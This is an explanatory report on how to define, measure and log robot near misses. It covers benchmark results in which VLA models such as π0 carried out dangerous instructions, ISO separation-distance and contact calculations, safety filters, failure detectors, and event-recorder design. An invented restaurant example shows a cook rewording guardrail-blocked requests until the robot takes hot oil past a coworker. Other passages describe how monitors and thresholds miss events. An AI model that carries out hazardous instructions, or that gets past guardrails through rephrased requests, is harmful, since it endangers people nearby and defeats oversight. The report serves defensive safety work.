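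The researchers recorded how far each run got. A run reached the "attempt" stage when the gripper came within ten centimetres of the relevant object, and the "commit" stage when the robot or the object reached a position from which the dangerous result was imminent. "Success" meant the robot completed the dangerous task. Chen and colleagues call runs that reached the commit stage but went no further "near-miss hazardous commitments".

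The model π0 reached the commit stage in 61% of unsafe runs on average and completed the task in 33%. The other 28% of runs, which reached the commit stage but didn't complete the task, were near misses in this sense. Someone who looked only at the final result would have counted them as safe, although the robot had often only fumbled the object. Comparing two other models on the power-socket task shows the same problem. NORA completed the unsafe task slightly less often than VLA-Adapter (34% of runs against 36%) but reached the commit stage more often (62% against 46%).

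The results carried over to a real robot arm, with a soft mannequin in place of the baby. π0 completed the safe handover in 89 of 100 trials and the hazardous one in 82. Once its training included examples in which the arm approached the object but turned back, it completed none of 100 hazardous handovers but still completed 83 safe ones. Zero in 100 is good evidence of improvement, but the true rate could be as high as about 3%. In the simulator, many of the remaining failures involved tasks whose safe and unsafe versions looked alike, including handing things to a baby.

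These experiments show that a robot can do something dangerous while moving normally, but not how often that happens in service, because the researchers gave the dangerous instructions deliberately. A "success" in these experiments is also different from an injury. If a real robot handed a toddler a knife and a parent took it away in time, nobody would get hurt, but the completed handover would be a near miss.

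Measuring the distance between the blade and the child would help, but the robot would first have to recognise both, and it would bring the knife just as close to a cook who asked for it. Some of the benchmark's hazards, such as putting a phone on a cooktop or mixing cleaning products, don't require anyone to be nearby. Kim and colleagues likewise define safety as more than avoiding collisions and excessive force, and include hazardous instructions and misunderstood goals. Near misses of this kind need their own class, based on what the robot is handling, who receives it and where.

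Such a class is harder to apply consistently. When Chen and colleagues asked a vision-language model to judge the tasks, it detected 93% of hazards to people but also flagged 22% of the comparable safe tasks. It missed every hazard to property, such as throwing away valuables. It caught 83% of all hazards when it had both the images and the instruction, but only 24% with images alone, so a monitor for this class needs both. People will also disagree, for instance about how old a child must be to have a table knife.

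An operator can use a written list of dangerous combinations, such as a blade and a small child, to make the judgements more consistent, although the list will miss anything nobody thought of. The operator should also report these events separately from near misses based on distance or force, because a new version of the judging model could otherwise change the total without any change in how the robots behave.

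### Five classes of near miss

The classes below cover the cases above. They apply only when there was no injury or damage of the kind under review. An operator would have to set its own limits for them.

| Class | Count it when | Don't count it when | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact | The robot or its load unintentionally touches a person or something they are holding | The touch is part of the task, as in a normal handover | The kicked remote, if nobody got hurt and nothing broke |
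| Proximity | The robot, its load or a spill misses a person by less than the written limit | The robot stops with room to spare | Oil lands where a child stood a second earlier |
| Loss of stability | The robot falls, topples or thrashes with someone in reach | It falls in an empty, closed area, which is a hazard | The H1 in the factory |
| Human rescue | A person prevents harm after the robot's own safeguards have failed to | An operator takes over an ordinary task | Security staff pull the festival robot away |
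| Contextual hazard | The object, the recipient or the setting makes a normal movement dangerous | The same action is safe for that person in that place | A toddler receives a knife |

Near misses in which a person prevented the harm have their own class because the automatic safeguards weren't enough. This applies even if the person was there to intervene, since a security guard, for example, may not be watching next time.

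An event can belong to several classes, so the operator should count it once and label it with every class that applies. The May event was a loss of stability, a proximity near miss and a human rescue. If a parent takes the knife from the toddler, the event is a contextual hazard and a human rescue.

The same labels are useful for accidents. The Online Citizen reports that earlier in 2026 a G1 lost its balance in front of a crowd, fell and thrashed, bloodying a man's nose. If the operator labels that accident a loss of stability, engineers can find falls with the same label that hurt nobody and check whether they had the same cause.

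## Measuring how close an action came to a physical limit

Counting a near miss when hot oil lands "within half a metre" of a child requires measuring that distance. The margin is how far an action stayed inside a safety boundary, and it is negative if the action crossed the boundary. If a pan has to stay at least 50 centimetres from a child, the margin is 10 centimetres when it passes at 60 and minus 10 when it passes at 40. Margins can also be in seconds, newtons or metres per second, and the same movement can look comfortable on one measure and alarming on another.

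### The distance a robot needs to stop

The simplest measure is separation distance, the gap between a person and the nearest part of the robot. It is hard to interpret by itself, because 50 centimetres is plenty for a slow arm and too little for a fast one. Engineers therefore compare it with the protective separation distance, the gap a robot needs in order to stop before it reaches someone. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) sets out the six terms that ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for robots working beside people, adds together:

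required distance = human travel + robot travel during reaction + stopping distance + intrusion allowance + sensor error + robot position error

The intrusion allowance covers how far a hand can get past the edge of a sensor's field before the sensor registers it.

Suppose a person walks towards a robot at 1.6 metres per second while the robot moves towards them at 1 metre per second. The robot takes 0.1 seconds to react and another 0.3 seconds to stop, braking at a constant rate. The last three terms add up to 0.3 metres.

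| Term | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Human travel while the robot reacts and stops | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) | 0.64 m |
| Robot travel during reaction | 1 × 0.1 | 0.10 m |
| Stopping distance | 1 × 0.3 ÷ 2 | 0.15 m |
| Allowances | | 0.30 m |
| Required distance | | 1.19 m |

If the sensors measured a gap of 0.95 metres at that moment, the margin was 0.95 − 1.19 = −0.24 metres.

A collision can still be avoidable when the margin is negative. The first three terms add up to 0.89 metres, so if every measurement was exact, the robot could have stopped with six centimetres to spare. But it had lost most of the allowance for error. Whether that counts as a near miss depends on the operator's written rule.

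The same calculation can set a speed limit. Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, give the highest speed at which a robot may approach someone, which can be written as

*v* = √(*u*² + (*aT*)² + 2*a*(*S* − *C*)) − *aT* − *u*,

where *u* is the person's speed, *a* the robot's braking rate, *T* its reaction time, *S* the current gap and *C* the allowances. In the example, the limit at 0.95 metres is 0.71 metres per second. The robot was therefore going 0.29 metres per second too fast, which an engineer may find easier to act on than a missing 24 centimetres.

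A robot cell can apply the rule with a laser scanner and two zones. In *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026), the robot slows steadily as a person crosses the outer warning field and stops if they enter the inner protective field. A monitor that logged only stops would miss everyone who turned back in the warning field, and those approaches could show that a walkway runs too close to the robot.

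The required distance depends heavily on the speed that engineers assume for the person. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) cites the standard ISO 13855, which assumes 1.6 metres per second for a walking person and 2 for a reaching hand or arm. *Distributed Virtual Model Control* assumed only 0.8 because its workspace was small. With that paper's other values and a constant braking rate, the required distance is about 35 centimetres at 0.8 metres per second and would be 53 at 1.6. A gap of 45 centimetres would therefore have a positive margin at the lower speed but a negative one at the higher speed. The paper's experiments also measured how long the robot stayed closer than the required distance, which helps to distinguish brief breaches from prolonged ones.

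A humanoid's stopping time is also uncertain. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* explains that it depends on how the robot balances and where it is in its stride, so engineers have to use the worst stopping time they have measured. A margin based on the average would make the action look safer than it was. The robot may also be walking towards the person, which adds to the closing speed.

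Separation distance doesn't include what the robot is carrying unless someone adds it. If a robot holds a pan 30 centimetres in front of its hand, the distance should be measured from the pan, and the pan's contents can splash further.

### What the current standards require

In 2025 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) moved most of the requirements in ISO/TS 15066 into a new edition of ISO 10218-2, the standard for installing industrial robots. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025) puts the separation distance in Annex L, which is normative, so anyone who claims to meet the standard has to follow it. The contact limits are in Annex M, which is informative and therefore guidance. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026) compared the texts in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* and report that the distance formulas moved into Annex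 L and the contact limits kept their values. The 2016 calculation therefore remains in the current standard and now has a stronger status. ISO (2025) still lists ISO/TS 15066 as a complement to the new edition.

ISO 10218 covers workplaces that exclude or restrict the public and allow only working adults near the robot. Its first part, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), excludes household products and service robots in places open to the public. The operator of a home robot can still use the formula because the physics is the same, but has to reconsider the inputs. For example, a child can run faster than 1.6 metres per second and may not walk away when the robot slows down.

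### Time to collision

Time to collision is the gap divided by the speed at which it is closing. In the example, the person and the robot approach each other at a combined 2.6 metres per second, so the 0.95-metre gap would close in 0.37 seconds if neither slowed down. Time to collision helps compare encounters at different speeds, because a one-metre gap leaves ten seconds at 0.1 metres per second but half a second at 2 metres per second.

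Time to collision can't measure danger when nothing is moving. A robot holding a hot pan still, ten centimetres from a child's face, has no time to collision because the gap isn't closing. Pandey, Parasuraman and Doshi (2025), in *FRESHR-GSI*, make the same criticism of an older danger index, which multiplies a distance term by a speed term and so rates a stationary robot as no risk however close it is.

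One paper proposes an index that subtracts the robot's stopping distance from the distance between the robot and a person, then scales the result from 0 at 46 centimetres to 1 at 3.7 metres. When several people are present, the index stays close to the lowest individual score. In the paper's example, three people score 0.7, 0.9 and 0.4, and an average of 0.67 would hide the person at most risk.

Their index has a blind spot of its own. It adjusts each score for the person's direction, using

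1 − (1 − *g*) cos θ,

where *g* is the score for someone directly ahead and θ is the angle between the person and the robot's heading. For somebody directly to the side, cos θ is zero and the score is a perfect 1 at any distance. That may suit a delivery robot that only drives forwards, but not a humanoid that can swing an arm sideways.

### Force, pressure and the part of the body

Contact limits apply once the robot touches someone. The standards distinguish transient contact, in which the body part can recoil, from quasi-static contact, in which the robot clamps it against something. They give separate limits for 29 regions of the body. Force and pressure both matter, because a push of 100 newtons puts far more pressure on the body through the tip of a fork than through a padded palm.

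Engineers can turn a force limit into a speed limit before any contact occurs. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) describes how the calculation treats the body region as a spring and limits the energy that the impact can transfer. If *F* is the force limit, *k* the stiffness of the body region, and *m* the combined effective mass, the result is

*v* = *F* / √(*km*),  with  1/*m* = 1/*m*(robot) + 1/*m*(body region).

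Suppose a body region has a force limit of 200 newtons, a stiffness of 50,000 newtons per metre and an effective mass of 3 kilograms (these values are invented). If the robot's effective mass is 6 kilograms, the combined mass is 2 kilograms and the speed limit is 0.63 metres per second. If the robot hits the person at 0.5 metres per second, the margin is 0.13 metres per second.

A robot without touch-sensitive skin can estimate the force of a contact from the torques at its joints. In *LiHRA*, Plahl, Katranis and colleagues (2025) subtract the joint torques that a model of the arm predicts from the torques the robot measures. The difference should come from an external force, such as the contact when the robot's arm presses on a person's shoulder. They recorded six scenarios with a real robot arm, three of which included a staged collision.

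This estimate has several limitations. If the model has the wrong weight for the pan, part of the pan's weight appears as an external force. The torques don't show which part of the body the robot touched or how large the contact area was, so they can't give the pressure. A normal handover also produces a force, which is why the recordings include intentional contact. In a proximity near miss, the contact force is zero whether the arm missed by a centimetre or a metre.

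### Balance

A two-legged robot can hurt someone by falling, so its balance needs a margin as well. While it stands still on flat ground, its centre of mass must be above the area its feet enclose. The static margin is the distance from the point on the ground directly below the centre of mass to the nearest edge of that area.

A moving robot needs more room because its momentum carries it on. A standard approximation treats the robot as an upside-down pendulum and gives the margin as

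*b* − *v*√(*l*/*g*),

where *b* is the static margin, *v* the speed of the centre of mass towards the edge, *l* its height and *g* the acceleration due to gravity. For a centre of mass 0.9 metres high and 10 centimetres inside the edge, the margin is 10 centimetres at rest. At 0.3 metres per second it is about 1 centimetre, and at 0.4 it is minus 2, which means that the robot has to take a step or use its arms to avoid falling.

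A negative value is normal during walking, since each step catches the body as it tips forward. Counting every negative value as a near miss would therefore flag most strides. Values well outside the robot's usual range for that movement are more useful. The formula also fails for a robot hanging from a crane, like the H1 at REK, because its feet don't support it. The formula measures only the robot, so the monitor has to check separately whether anyone is close enough for the robot to fall on.

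### When a filter changes the command

A safety filter sits between the model that chooses a movement and the motors. It passes safe commands through and alters unsafe ones. Many filters use a control barrier function, *h*(*x*), where *x* is the current state, such as the positions and speeds of the robot and the person. The function is positive inside the safety boundary, zero on it and negative outside, so it is itself a kind of margin. The filter accepts a command only if

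d*h*/d*t* ≥ −γ*h*,

where d*h*/d*t* is the rate at which the margin changes and γ is a positive number that engineers choose. When *h* is large, the margin may shrink quickly. As *h* approaches zero it may shrink only slowly, and at zero it may not shrink at all. If the robot starts inside the boundary and every command meets the condition, *h* never becomes negative, provided that the model of the movement is right.

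Among the commands that meet the condition, the filter selects the one closest to the original. The correction is the difference between the two commands. Suppose *h* is the gap to a motionless person minus 0.25 metres, and γ is 2 per second. At a gap of 0.45 metres, *h* is 0.20 metres, so the robot may approach at no more than 0.4 metres per second. If the model commands 1 metre per second, the correction is 0.6 metres per second.

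From the distances and speeds alone, an engineer would see a robot approaching gently and stopping in time. The correction shows that the model commanded a speed two and a half times what the filter allowed. The robot looks safe only because the filter keeps intervening, and the filter would not intervene if a camera failed to detect the person. A rise in corrections after a software update can therefore indicate a worse model before the physical margins change.

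Feng and colleagues suggest measuring how controllable a robot is by how often it satisfies its barrier functions and how fast its hardware interlocks respond. Both are worth recording, but a robot could satisfy its barrier functions 100% of the time even if its filter corrects it every few seconds. The size and frequency of these corrections would distinguish it from a robot that is seldom corrected.

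A smaller γ makes the filter intervene earlier, so an operator can compare corrections between two robots only if both use the same γ. A large correction may also result from somebody running into the room rather than from an error by the model.

Parma and colleagues built a filter that bases *h* on the smallest gap it predicts during an emergency stop, minus 0.25 metres. It accounts for the person's acceleration and repeats the prediction 500 times a second. If no command satisfies every constraint, the robot brakes as hard as it can. Each such fallback is worth logging separately, because the filter can no longer guarantee the margin at that moment.

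The results also show why the direction of a correction matters. In simulated runs of 15,000 seconds, a standard speed limiter completed 41 laps of a task and a simple barrier filter completed 994. But the simple filter pushed the arm off its path, which could send it into a wall or confuse the person beside it. A second version of the filter slowed the arm along its path and limited how far it could stray. This reduced the average path error by 63% in simulation and by about half in a trial on a real arm.

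### A measured example: time to human in TRACE

*TRACE* (Lyu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) shows how a correction can distort a measured margin. In the paper, a simulated robot follows a person described in words, sometimes among people who look similar. Training the robot to follow more persistently also raised its collision rate in these crowded scenes from 11.01% to 13.78% of episodes.

They then added a gate, a small network that scores the risk of collision at every step. If the score reaches 0.868, the gate cuts the robot's forward speed to a quarter and its sideways speed to 60%, but lets it keep turning towards the person. Collisions fell to 9.83% of episodes. Unlike a control barrier function, the gate has no mathematical guarantee.

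Lyu and colleagues recorded the robot's distance to the person and its "time to human", which is that distance divided by its forward speed. The table covers 600 episodes with and without the gate.

| | Without the gate | With the gate, not triggered | With the gate, triggered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | 56,292 | 58,472 | 871 |
| Median distance | 1.52 m | 1.54 m | 0.86 m |
| Median time to human | 8.6 s | 8.6 s | 11.7 s |
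| Time to human, 10th percentile | 3.3 s | 3.3 s | 1.3 s |

The median time to human was longer when the gate triggered, even though the robot was much closer to the person, because the calculation uses the speed after the correction. Cutting the forward speed to a quarter makes the time to human four times as long. Sorting the steps by median time would therefore make the dangerous ones look the safest. An operator can avoid this by calculating the time twice, once with the speed the model output and once with the speed the robot used.

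The bottom row does show the danger, because a tenth of the triggered steps had a time to human of 1.3 seconds or less. A monitor should therefore record the shortest times as well as the typical ones.

Time to human also does not account for the person's movement. In the earlier example, it would be 0.95 seconds, although the robot and the person would meet in 0.37 seconds. It is also calculated from the size of the robot's forward speed without its direction, so it does not distinguish a robot backing away from one approaching at the same speed.

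### Detectors that predict failure

A learned failure detector estimates whether a robot's current attempt is going wrong, for instance because it has a poor grip on a pan, rather than measuring a physical quantity such as distance or force. SAFE (Gu et al., 2025) learns from successful and failed runs to compute a failure score from the internal signals of a vision-language-action (VLA) model. FIPER (Römer et al., 2025) needs only successful runs to set its thresholds. It measures how unfamiliar the robot's observations are and how uncertain its next movements are, and raises an alarm only when both are high over a short period.

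Both use conformal prediction, a way of setting a threshold from past examples. In its simplest form, an engineer collects 50 successful runs, notes the highest failure score in each and sorts the 50 scores. For a false alarm rate of at most 10%, the threshold is the 46th lowest score, because 0.9 × 51 rounds up to 46. SAFE refines this with a threshold that changes during a task.

The 10% limit on false alarms holds only if new successful runs resemble the 50 in the calibration set. A new kitchen or a software update can break that assumption, and the engineer then has to recalibrate. The calculation also does not limit how many failures the detector misses. In the hypothetical fleet of 10,000 robots, each doing 50 tasks a day, a 10% rate could produce about 50,000 false alarms a day.

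Both teams tested their detectors in simulation and on real robots, and each found that its detector outperformed the earlier methods it tried. The real robots performed laboratory tasks, so the results don't show how well either detector would work in homes. Predicting failure also differs from predicting danger, since a robot can drop a sponge harmlessly or complete a task unsafely. If the 50 successes include unsafe runs, the detector learns to accept them. A failure score is most useful alongside information about what the robot is holding and who is nearby.

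A general vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, could watch for collisions without special training. Wang, Xu and Huang (2026), in *Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human–Robot Collaboration*, tested three such models on simulated clips. In one task, the models had to warn of collisions up to about a second ahead without raising an alarm when the robot and the person merely came close. In a second task, they had to recognise a collision in progress. No model scored above 56% on either task, averaged across the three possible answers. An expert given the same kind of clips reached 74%.

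With cameras on the robot's arm and the person's head, the models falsely warned of a collision in 14% to 92% of the near misses, depending on the model and the type of image. Replacing the camera views with an overhead map of everyone's movements cut one model's rate to 6%, but made it much worse at recognising a collision that was already happening. Google DeepMind has since released a newer version of that model, so the rates may have changed, and an operator would have to measure them before relying on a count of such warnings.

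### How sensors and thresholds change the count

Changing a threshold can change the number of recorded events without any change in the robot. Lyu and colleagues took one set of 149,149 steps and counted how many had a risk score above different thresholds. At a threshold of 0.80, the gate would have flagged 4.37% of the steps, or about 6,500. At 0.92, it would have flagged 0.48%, or about 700. The rate also depends on whether steps or episodes are counted. At the threshold they chose, the gate triggered on 1.6% of steps but in 31% of episodes.

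A distance reading depends on which points it is measured between. In Lyu and colleagues' collision episodes, the smallest distance recorded in each episode had a median of about 46 centimetres. They probably measured between the centres of the robot and the person, which can be well apart even when the surfaces touch. A monitor that used those readings and counted only distances below 30 centimetres would have missed at least half of the collisions.

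Random sensor error can inflate a count. Suppose 100 passes actually came five centimetres inside a limit and 400 stayed five centimetres outside it. If the sensor's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of five centimetres, about 84 of the first group and 63 of the second would be measured as inside the limit. The operator would count about 147 events instead of 100, because there were more harmless passes to misclassify than dangerous ones.

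Taking the smallest reading from an encounter adds another bias. If a person stands still beside a stopped robot for two seconds and the same sensor takes 20 independent readings, the lowest will be about nine centimetres too short on average. Smoothing the readings reduces this error but can also hide a real but brief approach.

Slow sampling has the opposite effect. At the roughly ten frames a second that Plahl and colleagues recorded, the person and robot in the first example would come 26 centimetres closer between frames, so the sensor could miss the moment when they were nearest. Missing detections are a bigger problem. Pandey and colleagues discard body points that their detector places with less than 90% confidence, and make no estimate when it detects nobody. This keeps bad readings out, but a person pressed against the robot may be mostly outside the camera's view, so data could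 be missing for the most dangerous seconds.

*TRACE* also shows how much a result can depend on perfect sensing. The gate's main test took people's positions, and which person the robot should follow, directly from the simulator. When Lyu and colleagues used an ordinary camera-based detector instead, collisions at first seemed to fall by 1.09 percentage points. They then ran the robot with and without the gate at the same time, and the difference shrank to 0.22 points, no larger than the difference between two identical robots. With the simulator's perfect detection, the same kind of test still gave a reduction of 3.77 points.

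Replacing a camera or a detection model can make the number of recorded near misses rise or fall for reasons unrelated to safety. Running the old and new versions on the same recorded week would show how much of the change comes from the new equipment or model, but this works only if the robot kept the original readings.

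## What an event record should contain

An event record is the stored data about one flagged instruction or near miss. It should let an investigator who wasn't there work out what the robot did.

### Twelve fields

| Field | What to store | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Timestamps from one synchronised clock, plus each device's own clock reading | What happened first? |
| Software | Versions and settings of the planner, VLA, guardrail and safety functions | Could other robots have the same fault? |
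| Hardware | Robot, gripper, sensors, last calibration | Did a worn or replaced part contribute? |
| Task | The job, the current step and the load | What was the robot doing, and with what? |
| Instruction | Original words, transcript and source, such as an account, a voice or a sign | Who or what asked for this? |
| Observations | The images and sensor readings that the models received | What could the robot detect? |
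| Proposed action | The plan and motion that the models produced | What might have happened without safeguards? |
| Guardrail decision | Verdict, score, rule and stage | Which check worked, and which didn't? |
| Executed action | Measured positions, speeds and forces | What did the robot do? |
| Human intervention | Who was in control, and any takeover or rescue | Did a person prevent the harm? |
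| Margin | The measured value and the limit applied | How close did it come? |
| Outcome | Injury, damage, spills, and how anybody checked | Did it cause harm? |

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends most of these fields for robot logs. Monitoring for probing and near misses adds fields for the source of the instruction and the margin.

The record needs both the proposed and the executed action, so that an engineer can calculate how much the safety filter corrected the model.

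The software and hardware fields let an engineer rerun the event. The same survey notes that camera placement, payloads, control settings and even random seeds can change a robot's results, so the record needs more than the model's name. With the original observations and exact settings, an engineer can check whether the model produces the same motion. This test is better evidence than an explanation the model generates afterwards, which may have little to do with what caused the motion.

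For human intervention, the survey recommends recording who or what was in control, when that changed, what information supported the handover, and whether the recipient took over. A remote operator may not notice that they have been given control of an arm, which leaves nobody steering it.

The outcome field should allow "unknown". An empty field could mean that nobody was hurt or that nobody looked.

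### Saving the seconds before a trigger

A near miss is usually over before anyone knows to save the data. A recorder can therefore write continuously to a rolling buffer, a fixed amount of memory in which new data overwrite the oldest. When a trigger occurs, the recorder copies the preceding seconds to permanent storage, adds the seconds that follow, and protects the copy from overwriting.

Cars already have event data recorders, which save readings such as speed and braking from just before a crash. *Event Data Recorders* (2026), a rule from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, increases the required recording from five seconds at two readings a second to 20 seconds at ten, phased in between 2028 and 2031. Five seconds covered less than 1% of the total time of events at intersections, while 20 seconds can capture up to 95% of the stages of crossing one. Two readings a second could also miss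 a driver briefly pressing the wrong pedal. NHTSA could not estimate how many lives the extra data would save, so it justified the change by the better reconstruction of crashes.

An event record needs to reach further back for instructions than for sensor data. Distances and joint positions can change within tenths of a second, but a person may take minutes to reword a request. Instructions also take up much less storage than video. If a robot's cameras produce one megabyte a second, a day of video takes up 86 gigabytes, while 50 transcribed instructions with their verdicts might take up 50 kilobytes. An operator could therefore overwrite video every few minutes but keep instructions for weeks, if privacy rules allow. When a protective stop triggers the recorder, the recorder can save 30 seconds of video and attach the earlier instructions.

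### Choosing the trigger

An impact can trigger a crash recorder, but a near miss has none. The UN working group on vehicle recorders left near misses to a second phase. As of March 2026, the group still had to clarify the concepts and what they would contribute to safety, according to its notes listed on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation.

For a robot, the trigger could be a protective stop, a small margin, a large correction by the safety filter, a fall or a human takeover. Other triggers can come from the instruction stream, such as a guardrail block or a suspicious cluster. A button would let people nearby report events that the sensors miss.

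Triggers that are too sensitive save too much data. In OICA and CLEPA's *Time-series data-recording triggers for heavy vehicles* (2026), the trade bodies for vehicle makers and suppliers object that sudden deceleration is an unreliable sign of a crash and too sensitive a trigger for storing data over several months. The first objection is weaker for near misses, because a sudden stop may be the event to study, but the second still applies. In the invented fleet of 10,000 robots, one 30-second video per robot per day takes up 300 gigabytes a day, and 40 per robot take up 12 terabytes. CLEPA's *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026) warns that excessive data retention could needlessly increase cloud storage costs. Suppliers have a commercial interest in saying so, but the fleet figures support their concern.

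One compromise is to save only numerical data for weak triggers and add video for strong ones. The recorder should also save some randomly chosen moments, since triggered events alone can't show what the triggers missed.

A trigger based on a robot's instructions can come after the relevant video has been deleted. In the earlier example of five requests to three restaurant robots, reviewers did not see the cluster until Wednesday, and Monday's video would have been deleted well before then. Saving a short clip for every moderately suspicious instruction would avoid this, but it would also mean keeping video of more innocent people.

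### Storage, lost connections and tampering

A record stored on the robot doesn't depend on a connection, but it can be lost if the robot burns or is stolen, or if the owner deliberately destroys it. A copy in the cloud survives the loss of the robot, but only if the upload finishes first. For automated vehicles, GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes guidance that permits either location, as long as investigators can retrieve the data through an interface that follows a publicly available standard.

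A robot that works offline can save each record locally, upload the small fields first when it reconnects, and keep its copy until the server confirms receipt. Numbering the records makes it possible to tell missing records from a period with no events.

A power cut can also erase the record, because buffers often use memory that loses its contents without electricity. In cars, capacitors supply backup power to finish saving data after a crash, and carmakers told NHTSA that saving 20 seconds of data would require larger ones. Robots have the same problem, since people naturally switch off a thrashing robot. An engineer did that to the flailing H1 in May 2025, and an unprotected buffer would have lost its data.

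Someone may also want to change the record. A group from the engineering association IEEE warned NHTSA that outsiders could use a car's diagnostic port to copy or delete crash data, and proposed locking the data with encrypted digital keys. NHTSA declined to adopt the group's standard because it was outside the scope of this rule.

A robot's recorder can make changes detectable by linking the saved records in a chain. For each record *r*ᵢ it computes

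*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *r*ᵢ),

where *H* is a cryptographic hash, a function that turns data into a short code and makes it impractical to find different data with the same code. Changing or removing a record changes every later code. Someone who controls the whole recorder could still recompute the chain, so the operator should regularly send the latest code to an outside party. *Valid Compliance Evidence for Fleets of Autonomous Robots* (2026) goes further and proposes independent monitoring, with a dedicated component that produces evidence of how the robot behaved.

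The original data can still be wrong. If a camera fails to detect a person, the chain preserves that error. An attacker can also fill the memory without altering any records by repeatedly setting off a sensitive trigger, so the recorder needs a rule for which saved events to keep.

### From car recorders to the ethical black box

A car's event data recorder would leave out much of what investigators would need after a robot incident. The EU's legal definition of the recorder, published on EUR-Lex, excludes audio and video. The recorder's time series can show that a vehicle braked, but investigators would also want to know what somebody asked the robot to do.

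A separate recorder for automated driving adds timestamped flags that show whether a human or the machine was driving. New UN regulations require this recorder in automated vehicles, according to UN News (2026). Guidance listed by GlobalAutoRegs also covers the moments when the system leaves the conditions it was designed for or falls back to a safer state. A proposed amendment, also on GlobalAutoRegs, would require images from seven seconds before a trigger to seven seconds after it.

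Seven seconds of recording before a collision may not cover a whole handover. Britain's Department for Transport gave the working group an example from a US crash investigation in which the car issued three stages of alerts, the first lasting five seconds and the second eight. If the collision came in the third stage, a seven-second recording would miss the first stage entirely, and an investigator could wrongly conclude that the driver had little warning. A recording could cut off a handover to a robot's remote operator in the same way.

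Winfield and Jirotka (2017), in *The case for an ethical black box*, proposed a robot equivalent of the flight data recorder, which would continuously store sensor readings and the robot's internal status. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) noted that researchers still had to determine which data to record, how often, over what period and how to keep them private.

By 2022 the project had tested recorders on two research robots, the e-puck and the MIRO, according to Robohub's *A draft open standard for an Ethical Black Box* (2022). The draft standard in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) comes much closer than the car recorders to joining a robot's two streams. It has fields for the text of a command, the robot's reply, its decision and the reason for it, and the demanded and actual positions of each motor. Data flow only from the robot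 to the recorder, so the recorder can't interfere with the robot.

The draft has weaknesses for the robots considered here. Nearly all the operational fields, including commands and decisions, are optional, so a compliant recorder could omit them. The draft has no standard field for a guardrail verdict, a margin or a change of control, although manufacturers can add their own. Its checksum catches accidental damage but not deliberate edits, because anyone who edits a record can calculate a new checksum. The suggested default is to record motors and short-range sensors once every two seconds. An arm moving at half a metre per second travels a metre in that time.

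The draft's sample log also shows, probably by accident, why timestamps need checking. A "Run" command appears between entries at 38 and 40 seconds past the minute, but its timestamp is 27.1 seconds, the same as that of an earlier "Halt".

In *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation*, Winfield, Webb and colleagues (2024) staged one of a series of mock accidents with volunteers, one of them wearing a powered exoskeleton. Other volunteers investigated by interviewing the wearer and witnesses and comparing their accounts with the black box data. Mock accidents are a sensible way to develop an investigation procedure, but they can't show whether commercial manufacturers will fit the recorders or whether the data will survive a real accident.

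### One invented event in two logs

Suppose a restaurant cook speaks to a robot that is holding a pan of hot oil while Ana, another cook, works nearby. Under the operator's written rule, a near miss occurs when hot oil comes within 0.50 metres of a person, but the robot's safety function doesn't register the load and applies a general limit of 0.30 metres. The times and measurements below are invented.

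| Time | Instruction log | Physical log |
|---|---|---|
| 19:04:12 | "Take the pan behind Ana." Blocked: hot load near a person | Arm still |
| 19:04:31 | "Go round the back of her with it." Blocked, same rule | Arm still |
| 19:04:50 | "She knows, just go behind." Blocked, same rule | Arm still |
| 19:05:21 | "Take the pan to the counter the short way." Allowed | Arm starts moving at 19:05:24 |
| 19:05:39.0 | No entry | Person at 0.80 m; filter cuts the commanded speed from 0.9 to 0.5 m/s |
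| 19:05:40.1 | No entry | Protective stop at 0.31 m; limit applied 0.30 m |
| 19:05:52 | No entry | Somebody pushes the arm back by hand |

An investigator who saw only the instruction log would probably conclude that the guardrail worked. It blocked three risky requests, and the cook then asked for something ordinary. The rewording might get the account flagged, but nothing in the log indicates that the last request brought the pan near anyone.

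Judging by the physical log alone, the event looks like a routine protective stop. The arm halted one centimetre outside its limit and touched nobody. A careful engineer might investigate why the model commanded 0.9 metres per second, but would have no reason to look for earlier refusals.

The joined record shows a near miss. The load was hot oil, so the right limit was 0.50 metres and the margin was −0.19 metres. In the recorded plan, "the short way" was the route behind Ana. The guardrail had blocked that route three times when the cook named her, then allowed it when he didn't. If he was probing, he now knows a wording that gets past the guardrail and roughly where the arm stops.

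This conclusion depends on the clocks agreeing. If the instruction server ran 30 seconds fast, the third refusal would appear at 19:05:20, four seconds before the arm moved, and the accepted request would appear after the stop. The investigator would think the robot had refused aloud and moved anyway, and would look for a fault that didn't exist. The length of the buffer matters too, because a 20-second buffer for both streams would keep the accepted request but lose all three refusals.

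The exchange could also have been innocent. A trolley may have been blocking the usual aisle during a busy service. Kitchen staff often call "behind" when they carry something hot past a colleague, so the cook may have warned Ana, which would make "She knows" true. His last request may have been a plainer way to ask for the pan.

The images could show whether there was a trolley, and the audio could show whether he warned her. The request would look more suspicious if the aisle was clear and another robot received the same wording the next day. The operator can give the safety function the 0.50-metre limit for hot loads, and make the guardrail check the route as well as the words, before these questions are settled.

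## What near-miss counts can show about the risk of harm

Suppose the restaurant collects 30 records like the one about Ana in a year, and nobody gets burned. The manager wants to know what those near misses imply about the chance of a burn next year. Safety researchers have argued about this kind of inference since the 1930s.

### Heinrich's ratio and a test in 27,446 mines

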